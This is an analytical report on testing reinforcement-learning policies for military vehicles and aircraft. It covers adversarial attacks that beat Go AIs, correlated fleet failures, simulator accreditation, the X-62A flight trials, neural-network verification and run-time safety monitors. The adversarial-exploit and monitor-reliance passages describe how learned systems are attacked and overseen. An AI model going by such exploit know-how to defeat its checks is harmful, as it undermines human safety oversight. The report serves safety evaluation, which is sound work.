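Ordinary test results would not have revealed the vulnerability to the ring attack. ELF OpenGo, another program with this vulnerability, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. By the zero-failure rule, 20 wins support a claim that the loss rate is below 14% against players like those, but they support no claim about an opponent who deliberately plays differently.

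Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. All three defended programs lost to newly trained opponents, although looking further ahead sometimes helped:

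| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
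| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which people easily learn to avoid. But defending against a known, fixed attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, attacking took 18 times as much as defending. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

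The win rates do not carry over to military vehicles. Go has exact rules and no noise, and the attackers could play as many practice games as they liked, while an enemy may get only a few encounters with a real vehicle. But an enemy who captures one and copies its software could practise in much the same way. The defender also has an easier task in Go, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, while an enemy on a battlefield can block roads, dazzle cameras and send decoys.

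Testers can train such an opponent themselves. If it succeeds, the policy is at least that exploitable, but a better-funded opponent might succeed even where theirs fails. Other searches need no training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which generates situations in which a policy for several interacting agents performs badly.

Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly adversaries can develop an exploit and how quickly defenders can counter it. For an RL policy, the defenders' time should include retesting. If the safety claim depends on 30,000 new runs, a patch that takes two days to train isn't ready until those runs are finished.

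### When a whole fleet shares one policy

A hundred vehicles with the same frozen policy will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas human drivers make different ones. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training may fail in identical ways across a force, possibly at the same time.

The average failure rate does not show this risk. Suppose 100 vehicles each make one trip a day, with a one in 10,000 chance of failure per trip. If failures are independent, the army loses one vehicle about every 100 days, and two or more on the same day only about once in 55 years. If every failure comes from a condition that affects the whole fleet, such as a particular jamming signal, the army loses all 100 vehicles at once, on average every 27 years. Total losses are the same over the long run, but a commander can replace single vehicles much more easily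 than 100 at once.

Fleet trials also provide less evidence when vehicles share the same conditions. If 100 vehicles each run one mission a day for 300 days, they complete 30,000 missions. But if failures depend on a shared condition, such as the day's weather, the trial has only 300 independent observations. It can then rule out failure rates above about 1% per day, but not rates as low as one in 10,000.

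Buying policies from two suppliers may reduce shared failures less than expected. The ring attack works against several Go programs from different developers, and the vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to an opponent that had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the common cause. Two contractors who use the same simulator and similar reward functions could produce the same blind spot, so testers should check each policy for every failure found in the other. A programme can also set a limit on how many vehicles may fail together, and install a new policy on a few vehicles before the rest.

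## Simulation evidence and flight trials

Most of the test runs supporting a safety claim have to be simulated, because driving or flying 30,000 real missions to test one version of a policy would be too expensive. An RL policy has usually been trained in the same simulator. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out that real flight data are scarce, costly and often classified, which leaves air combat developers with little alternative. But if developers and testers use the same simulator, an error in it can shape the policy without showing up in the tests.

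### How a shared error stays hidden

In an invented example, the goods vehicle approaches an obstacle at 5 metres per second. If it brakes as hard as the ground allows, it stops in a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2μ*g*)

where *v* is its speed, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and μ measures the friction between tyres and ground. In the simulator μ is 0.7, so the vehicle needs 1.8 metres. The reward favours progress, and the policy learns to brake late, 2 metres from the obstacle. It then completes 30,000 test runs without a collision, because μ is 0.7 in the test runs as well. On real wet grass with a μ of 0.5, the vehicle needs 2.5 metres and hits every obstacle it has to stop for.

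More runs would not have exposed the fault. The Department of Defense's simulation manual, *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from constant errors and does not shrink. The 30,000 runs nearly eliminated the statistical uncertainty but did not reduce the friction error.

An engineer who assumed the wrong friction could build the same fault into hand-written code. RL increases the risk because training tries a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score best in the simulator, which favours behaviours whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose 100 candidate policies would all score 10 in the real world, and the simulator's score for each is wrong by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 simulated scores will be about 12.5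 on average, and training selects the policy that earned it. Testing that policy in the same simulator will produce the same inflated score. Engineers may therefore have good evidence that a simulator is accurate on average and still be wrong to trust its score for the policy that training selected.

A policy may come to depend on a simulator bug, even if the reward function is correct. For example, if the simulated wheels never slip in reverse, the policy may learn to approach every obstacle backwards, and it will pass every test in that simulator.

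### Accrediting a simulator

US policy on whether to trust a simulation is in instruction 5000.61, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which took effect on 17 September 2024. It requires three things:

- **Verification** determines whether the simulation matches its developer's concept and specifications. For the goods vehicle, engineers would check that the code really applies a μ of 0.7.
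- **Validation**, in the sense that applies to simulators, checks the simulation against reality for its intended use. Engineers would brake a real vehicle on real ground and compare the distances.
- **Accreditation** is the official certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose, such as estimating collision rates on dry ground at up to 5 metres per second.

The statement of intended use has to cover the class of problem, how people will apply the simulation and what kind of output they will take from it. Under this definition, training a policy and testing one are different uses. A simulator accurate enough to test a controller that only drives forwards may be poorly suited to training a policy that will also try reversing.

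Manual 5000.102 sets out procedures for operational and live fire testing, but it applies only to simulations that help produce official test results in place of live data. A contractor's simulator used only for training appears to fall outside the manual, although instruction 5000.61 may still cover it. This would hardly matter for most software, but an RL policy may have learned behavior that depends on flaws in its training simulator, so a test team should ask for access to that simulator in the contract.

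Several of the manual's rules suit RL well. Planners must state how much of the operating range the live data will cover. The operational test agency may not accredit a simulation until engineers have verified and validated it for the relevant part of that range. Engineers may not validate a simulation with data they used to create, fit or train it. For example, if they use data from ten flights to correct an aircraft's simulated drag, they need data from other flights to show that the correction works.

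The manual is less strict about conditions for which no live data exist. It suggests sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed simulation, expert review, or separate validation of the parts. It also allows engineers to extrapolate from physical laws if they understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty. The lack of live data may still prevent accreditation in some cases.

The Department of Defense states in a footnote to its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that the methods in its simulation guidance cannot provide verification, validation and accreditation for conditions where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. In a highly nonlinear system, a small change in conditions may cause a large change in behaviour. Learned policies often behave this way, and live data are scarcest for wartime conditions.

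The footnote does not rule out all extrapolation. A frozen policy can run in the simulator as the same software that goes into the vehicle, so engineers need to model only its surroundings, not the policy itself. A physics model may predict the vehicle's stopping distance on an untested slope quite well. But a small error in the simulated surroundings can lead the policy to a different decision, and the closed loop may then amplify the difference. Engineers therefore need to know how small a change in input would alter the policy's decision, as well as how accurate the physics model is.

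A simulation cannot derive an enemy's choices from physics. Instruction 5000.61 makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for simulated foreign forces. The agency may know a missile's range, but it can hardly know what tactics an opponent will invent against a learned policy that no opponent has faced.

The Department of Defense interprets its instruction to mean that the policy itself is a "model" and so needs accreditation too. The guidebook reported in February 2025 that nobody had published procedures or standards for accrediting machine learning models.

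### Narrowing the reality gap

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. Domain randomisation tries to prepare a policy for it by varying the simulator. Each training episode draws the settings ξ, such as friction, sensor noise and wind, from a chosen distribution *p*, and training looks for the policy that maximises the average return:

maximise E_{ξ∼*p*}[*J*(π, ξ)]

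If the friction coefficient μ varies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the policy cannot detect how slippery the ground is, it has to brake 2.5 metres from the obstacle to be safe across that range. It will now stop in time on the wet grass. James Wang, a flight test engineer who worked on an Air Force project that used the method, told Aerospace America that the hope is that real-world dynamics will fall within the variations used in training.

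That hope can fail even in the simple braking example. Mud with a μ of 0.3 lies outside the range, and the vehicle needs 4.2 metres to stop on it. An effect missing from the simulator is harder to foresee. If the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the vehicle rolls 1.5 metres before it starts to slow, and it needs 3.3 metres even on dry ground with a μ of 0.7. Varying the friction did not cover this delay, because the simulator did not model it. Training also maximises an average, so if slippery ground is rare in the distribution, the best policy may still collide there. Widening the ranges has a drawback too, since a policy that must be safe on ice will be slow on tarmac.

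The Department of Defense recommends automatic domain randomisation for testing too, but warns that setting realistic ranges takes expertise in the relevant field. Testers should choose their own ranges, because using the developer's would test the policy against the same assumptions it was trained on.

A second simulator built by different people can help reveal when selection has inflated a policy's score. In the example of the 100 policies, a simulator with unrelated errors would give the winning policy about 10 on average instead of 12.5, and testers would notice the drop. But if both simulators used the same wind-tunnel tables and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second score would be about 12, and most of the exaggeration would remain. Even a more detailed simulator is not independent if it uses data from the simpler one.

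Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the policy on the vehicle's real computer and feeds it simulated sensor data. The Department of Defense warns that any setup other than the actual software on its intended processors may miss important failures, and that small errors in timing can make simulated behaviour inaccurate. An aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour covers 176 feet in a tenth of a second, so a delay missing from the training simulator could spoil a manoeuvre. The air, the ground and the enemy are still simulated, however, and the hardware runs in real time, so a test rig completes missions no faster than a vehicle would.

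Live tests come next, usually in stages that each replace part of the simulation with the real thing. Testers may start with a small or cheap substitute vehicle, then use the real one with a person aboard, and add real opponents last. The Department of Defense cautions that small substitutes may not behave like the full-size system and that tests on them can miss interactions within it. Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes the stages by letting a real aircraft respond to simulated opponents or missiles.

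### The X-62A flights

The best-documented live trials of RL in a military aircraft used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to imitate other aircraft. AI agents flew it in 12 tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California from 1 to 16 December 2022, according to the 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had also run the AlphaDogfight contest, fought simulated opponents at close range. AI flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours in these first tests, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy And Changing The Face Of Air Power* (2023).

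EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied ACE's agents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement does not describe these differences, which an outside tester would most want to know.

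DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more. This was probably reasonable, because a small aircraft handles differently from an F-16 and the X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take control if an agent misbehaved. Skipping the stage would be much harder to justify for an aircraft with nobody aboard.

ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024), and that September the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, but does not make that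 claim for all 21 flights or say who won.

The official announcements refer only to AI and machine learning in general, but Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study from June 2025, confirms that the company trained its agents by RL, with millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of steadily stronger opponents. The agents then went through detailed simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests before supervised flight.

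To qualify for live flight, Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage and to be destroyed in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. It also measured smoothness of control, gun accuracy and efficient use of G-loading. The safety rules required agents to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. The winning agent in AlphaDogfight had sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. The company describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority but does not say how many occurred.

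Shield AI also gives an example of the reality gap. On early flights, the test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, the engineers built it into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The simulated scores had not revealed this problem, or at least had not penalised it. The correction came from human judgement about good flying, so it does not show that the simulator became more accurate.

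The agents kept changing during the trials, with engineers updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Kohler puts the total changes at more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, but this figure gives little idea of how much the policies changed, because a policy's learned behaviour is stored in numbers rather than lines of code. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with one frozen policy, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 13% per flight. With several developers and repeated retraining, the flights don't support even that limit for any single policy.

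An Air Force Research Laboratory official told the 412th Test Wing that the design of the aircraft's safety trip system allowed engineers to fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems. This arrangement is sensible for research and works because the safety of the flight does not depend on the agent being safe. For the same reason, a safe flight is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

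### Flights in 2025 and 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft, lists other limits of the trials. The X-62A had not used real-world sensors, faced uncooperative opponents or flown in contested environments, and had only flown air-to-air missions. The agents had received clean data about opponents who followed the rules of the exercise. Later trials have removed some of these limits, but public accounts of them are less specific about how developers trained the agents.

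Have Remy, a 2025 project in which Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin built agents to evade missiles, focused on the transfer from simulation to flight. Participants told Aerospace America that the team trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and promoted the best to more detailed ones. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights in the autumn of 2025 with a real jet and a simulated missile.

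Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions and more than 100 test points in the air, where software monitored how closely each agent reproduced its simulated performance. This comparison is more useful than counting how many missiles the agents dodged, because no aircraft could have avoided some of them. The participants agreed that the agents had made the transition from simulation to flight, although neither account gives figures for the size of the gap between simulated and actual performance. The company could also recreate flight behaviour in its simulator, debug it and send an update within hours. Under manual 5000.102, a flight that engineers have used to adjust the simulator can no longer count towards validating it.

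Some of the agents' manoeuvres surprised the crew. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, and Wang floated out of the seat. A simulator can record negative G-forces, but someone has to decide beforehand that they matter. They might not matter to anyone if the aircraft is uncrewed, but they could still strain the airframe or fuel system.

In 2026, the X-62A used a real sensor, an infrared pod that tracked a live T-38 jet and fed its data to an agent, which flew 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). This is a substantial step because sensor errors are among the hardest things to simulate. As far as the announcement shows, the T-38 was still a cooperative target. That summer, Bennet's *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (2026) reported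 that the school had completed the HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS programmes, in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by its users.

AI agents have also flown aircraft other than the one-of-a-kind X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of a group of F-16s converted under the VENOM programme, with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control and leaves the core flight software unchanged. Having several similar aircraft would allow tests of agents flying together, which are not possible with a single X-62A.

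It is unclear from public accounts whether the agents in Have Remy, the infrared intercepts and the VENOM flights learned by RL. Billions of simulated missions would be consistent with RL, Lockheed Martin used it for AlphaDogfight, and the DARPA programme that will use the VENOM jets is called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, but these facts are not enough to confirm it.

| Trial | Live flights | Real elements | Simulated elements | RL publicly confirmed |
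|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, two programmes, December 2022 | 12 | Aircraft | Opponents, weapons | For Shield AI's agents |
| X-62A, ACE, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 | Aircraft; crewed F-16 opponent in September 2023 | Opponents on earlier flights | For Shield AI's agents |
| Have Remy, X-62A, autumn 2025 | About 6 | Aircraft | Missile | No |
| Infrared intercepts, X-62A, 2026 | 8 | Aircraft, sensor, target | None described | No |
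| VENOM F-16, 2026 | Not given | Aircraft | Not given | No |

DARPA expects this work to help future programmes, including Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. DARPA does not say in its announcement that any of those jets has flown an RL policy. They will have no cockpit for a safety pilot, so the flights to date are relevant only to the extent that results with a pilot aboard carry over to uncrewed aircraft.

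### What a safety pilot changes

Every trial in the table with public crew details had a pilot aboard, as did the 2025 flights in which an agent from the German company Helsing controlled a Saab Gripen E. Unlike simulations, such flights show that an agent can control a real aircraft in real air, with real delays and control surfaces, and they give experienced people a chance to notice behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

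Flight trials in which a crew can take control are poor evidence of what the agent would do alone, partly because a takeover ends the experiment. Suppose the crew takes control on 10 of 500 missions and the other 490 end without a crash. Without the crew, the agent's crash rate on those 500 missions could have been anywhere from 0%, if it would have recovered every time, to 2%, if it would have crashed every time. Engineers can start a simulation from the moment of each takeover and let the agent continue, but the result then depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

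Flight trials also depend heavily on the crew. In Have Remy, the crew took off, chose the scenario and the agent, and started each test from the tablet that held the agents. They took over when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded its safety limits. The agent never had to deal with a failing engine, a stray aircraft or a shortage of fuel, and a careful crew would not start a test in unrecoverable conditions. An unsupervised aircraft would need the policy or another component to handle all of this.

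The pilot may not have been able to prevent every accident. If the closing speed in the ACE dogfights was 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft would have covered the 2,000 feet between them in 1.1 seconds. At the 1,000-foot limit, less than 0.6 seconds would have remained. A pilot who waited for the agent to break the limit might have reacted too late, so safety must have depended heavily on planning the geometry of these passes beforehand. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was trusting those precautions at least as much as the AI when he rode in the front seat on 2 May 2024, a flight that Hatch and Kozaitis describe in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

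A programme could remove the pilot gradually by freezing the policy, reporting the takeover rate to its own reviewers, and having the safety pilot intervene only at limits that an automatic system could also enforce. The flights would then test the policy together with the system meant to replace the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that engineers flew one such limiter on the X-62A in September 2024, but with a human pilot in the loop.

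## Proving and enforcing safety limits

Testing cannot cover every condition, but engineers can get a stronger guarantee in two ways. They can prove mathematically that the trained policy never breaks a limit, or install a simpler system that overrides the policy when it is about to break one. Both methods require someone to specify the limit first. According to Ellis and colleagues, DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme combined the two methods, with proofs at design time and monitoring during operation.

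### Checking one output and checking the loop

A frozen policy is a fixed function, so a verification tool can prove statements about a whole range of inputs. The engineer specifies the range and a property of the output, for example that the policy commands a turn whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres straight ahead. The tool then proves the property for every input in the range, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

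Many tools calculate lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and then check whether the worst possible output still has the property. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. When the input could have either sign, the bounds become loose, and the tool may have to split the problem into two cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Good tools rule out most of them early, but Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists other approaches, including logic solvers and mixed-integer optimisation, but they face the same difficulty.

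A proof about a single output of the policy is called open-loop. It can show, for example, that the policy commands a turn, but not that the vehicle misses the obstacle, because the turn may come too late or the policy may turn back a second later. A closed-loop proof must cover the vehicle's motion as well as the network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Time-bounded reachability tracks the system for a fixed number of steps, while a discrete abstraction divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and can cover unlimited time.

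### Reachability step by step

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states instead of a single one. At each control step, the tool calculates every command the policy could give from that set, then every state the vehicle could be in after those commands, and repeats from the new set. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps analyzed from every state in the starting set.

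The exact sets soon become too complicated to calculate with, so tools usually replace each one with a simpler shape that contains it. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid because the shape includes every state the vehicle can reach. But it also includes states the vehicle cannot reach, and if one of those is unsafe, the proof fails even though the vehicle may be safe.

A small invented example shows how quickly this can go wrong. A vehicle should follow the centre of a lane, and *x* is its distance from the centre in metres, positive to the left and negative to the right. At each step, the policy's command *u* moves the vehicle halfway back:

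*u* = −*x*/2, so the next position is *x* + *u* = *x*/2

A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the lane centre is within 1 millimetre of it after ten steps. A crude tool records only that *x* lies between −1 and 1 and *u* between −0.5 and 0.5, without the link between them. It therefore has to allow for *x* = 1 together with *u* = 0.5, so its next set runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The set grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends 58 metres to each side of the centre.

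Splitting the starting set into 100 equal pieces tightens the bound after ten steps to about 0.6 metres. But a vehicle with four state variables, each split 100 ways, needs 100 million pieces. Better tools use more elaborate shapes that preserve much of the link between position and command, but they need more computing per step. Larger networks loosen the bounds and require more computing, because each layer adds its own approximation and the tool must process every layer again at each control step.

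### The ACAS Xu networks

For years, researchers have tested verification tools on ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to do nothing. Its designers calculated the policy from a Markov decision process and stored it as a very large table, which researchers then compressed about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. The networks select actions as an RL policy would, although they did not learn by trial and error.

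The standard ACAS Xu problems are open-loop. For example, one property requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether the aircraft would collide. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

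The researchers rounded each position, speed and heading to a grid before passing it to the networks, so they only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, calculating which states could have come one second earlier, one second before that, and so on. If a chain led back to a starting point beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, the system was unsafe.

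They usually found such a chain in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also failed from the same starting points. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

The proof succeeded for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, covering 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. However, the system is supposed to work from 100 feet per second upwards, and Bak and Tran found a near collision at 964 feet per second. Their proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could make it apply to the system that flies by building the rounding into the aircraft, probably with a small loss of performance.

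Random simulation would have made the aircraft look much safer. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, there were on average 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters, so about 93% of test campaigns of that size would find none. Across 150 million such encounters, no aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second had a near collision, so a tester could easily have concluded that speed made the aircraft safe.

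### What the tools can prove in 2026

Progress on single networks has been fast. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Early attempts at some of these problems took days or never finished. The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams a year earlier.

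Larger networks are still hard to verify. The best tool solved 63% of 60 new problems about image classifiers, which the benchmark's organisers had weighted towards difficult cases.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Second-placed Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written by prompting an AI), gave none. Some disputes arise from rounding in computer arithmetic, because a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check. Until then, a programme that relies on a proof would be wise to get it from two unrelated tools.

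Closed-loop verification is much further behind. Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 problems, and the tools could solve essentially the same ones as in 2025. None of the controllers had more than about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The York goods vehicle's 48 range readings alone would exceed the largest number of inputs.

One unsolved problem concerns an RL-trained controller that docks a small spacecraft with another. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

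speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance (in metres per second and metres)

The proof has to cover only 40 seconds, and simulated runs look stable, but the set that the tool CORA calculated "explodes over time", much as in the lane example. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of the limit. The starting conditions probably also contribute, because they include speeds within 2% of the limit, which leaves little room for over-approximation.

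A more encouraging example is a navigation problem in which a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal. Developers used RL to train two controllers for the robot, one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of possible states instead of single states. This makes the second controller less sensitive to small errors.

| Tool | Time to prove the ordinary controller | Time to prove the robust controller |
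|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds | 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | No result reported | 33 seconds |

A programme that wants a safety proof should state that requirement before training starts, because the training method can determine whether a proof is feasible.

Closed-loop proofs also depend heavily on the model of everything outside the network. In a problem based on ACAS X, with an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted range of accelerations, but found a near collision if the pilot makes the worst permitted choice. In another problem, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its command 20 times a second. The fourth tool modeled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

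Engineers can sometimes avoid step-by-step growth by proving a certificate, a function *h* that is zero or more only in safe states. If they can prove that whenever *h* ≥ 0 at one step, it is also ≥ 0 at the next, a vehicle that starts with *h* ≥ 0 stays safe indefinitely. They can combine the policy, the vehicle's motion and the certificate into one network and use a single-network tool to check every state in a bounded region. The 2026 single-network competition included 12 problems of this kind, with two to six state variables, and three tools solved them all. Two tools also solved all 80 problems about the stability of a quadrotor controller, while no other tool solved more than 11%. Those 80 problems replaced the quadrotor's real equations with a small network trained to imitate its physics, so the proofs do not apply directly to a real quadrotor.

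### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance accepts that the policy may be wrong. The design has an untrusted policy, a monitor, a switch and a trusted backup controller, and it repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. If the backup could still keep the vehicle within its limits from that state, the switch passes the policy's command on.
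4. Otherwise, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

Engineers call this a Simplex design. The policy can be arbitrarily large and hard to interpret, because the guarantee depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. Engineers can write these by hand as short programs and verify them by established methods. For this reason, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) keep machine learning out of the monitor in their safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

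The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, has not hit it yet, but no command can prevent the collision. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the states that break no limit from the smaller set of states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking one.

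Engineers can work out the boundary of that smaller set in advance and store it as a formula, which makes the monitor fast. But it is hard to find a formula that is safe without being far too cautious. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup before approving each command. In a pendulum experiment by Hamilton and colleagues, it simulated up to 100 steps ahead for each command.

### Working out when to brake

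Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, its backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *v* × delay + *v*² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.3 + 400/10 = 6 + 40 = 46 metres

The monitor must therefore order braking no later than 46 metres from a fixed obstacle.

This figure assumes the vehicle holds its speed until the brakes respond. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the policy could accelerate the vehicle at 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds before braking begins, and the vehicle would need about 51 metres to stop. A 2-metre error in the range sensor adds another 2 metres. If the sensor can detect obstacles only 40 metres away, no switching distance is enough at this speed, and the monitor must also keep the vehicle below about 18.5 metres per second, even by the simple formula.

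The braking figure matters most. On wet ground that allows only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 73 metres to stop. If the monitor still intervened only 46 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle would hit it at 12.6 metres per second (45 kilometres per hour), even though the monitor had worked as specified.

### Barrier functions and shields

A Simplex monitor leaves the policy alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Ignoring the brake delay, engineers could describe the same vehicle with

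*h* = *d* − *v*²/10

where *h* is the distance left over after a full stop. The vehicle is safe as long as *h* does not fall below zero, so the filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The constant α sets how strict the filter is. With α at 1 per second, a little algebra turns this condition into a limit on the acceleration *a*:

*a* ≤ 5(*h*/*v* − 1)

| Distance to obstacle at 20 m/s | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
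|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 40 metres | 5 m/s² |
| 60 metres | 20 metres | 0 |
| 50 metres | 10 metres | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 metres | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |

At each step, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's own. If the policy is slowing the vehicle gently at 60 metres, the filter changes nothing. Full braking always satisfies the condition as long as *h* starts at zero or more, so the filter always has a permitted command to choose. Engineers have to prove separately for every design that such a command always exists. This is harder with several limits at once, because a command that avoids one obstacle may steer the vehicle towards another.

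Shielding, in the form Hamilton and colleagues describe, removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Unlike constrained training, a shield acts on each command. It suits policies that choose from a short list, such as one that selects from 11 angles of attack every second for a simulated high-speed vehicle. The shield would remove any angle that led to a dangerous state, and the policy would choose from the rest.

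### Whether a policy comes to rely on its monitor

Developers can also run the monitor during training to protect any real hardware involved, but this may teach the policy unsafe behavior. If the policy issues a command that would cause a collision and the backup prevents it, training may credit that command with the backup's good result.

Hamilton and colleagues, including a researcher from the Air Force Research Laboratory, trained 880 agents to test this. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The docking tasks used the same distance-dependent speed limit that the verification tools could not prove the agents would obey. For each setup, they trained ten agents with different random seeds, then ran each agent 100 times with the monitor on and with it off. The table gives results for one learning algorithm, PPO, with a monitor that simulates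 its backup.

| Task | Penalty in training for triggering the monitor | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

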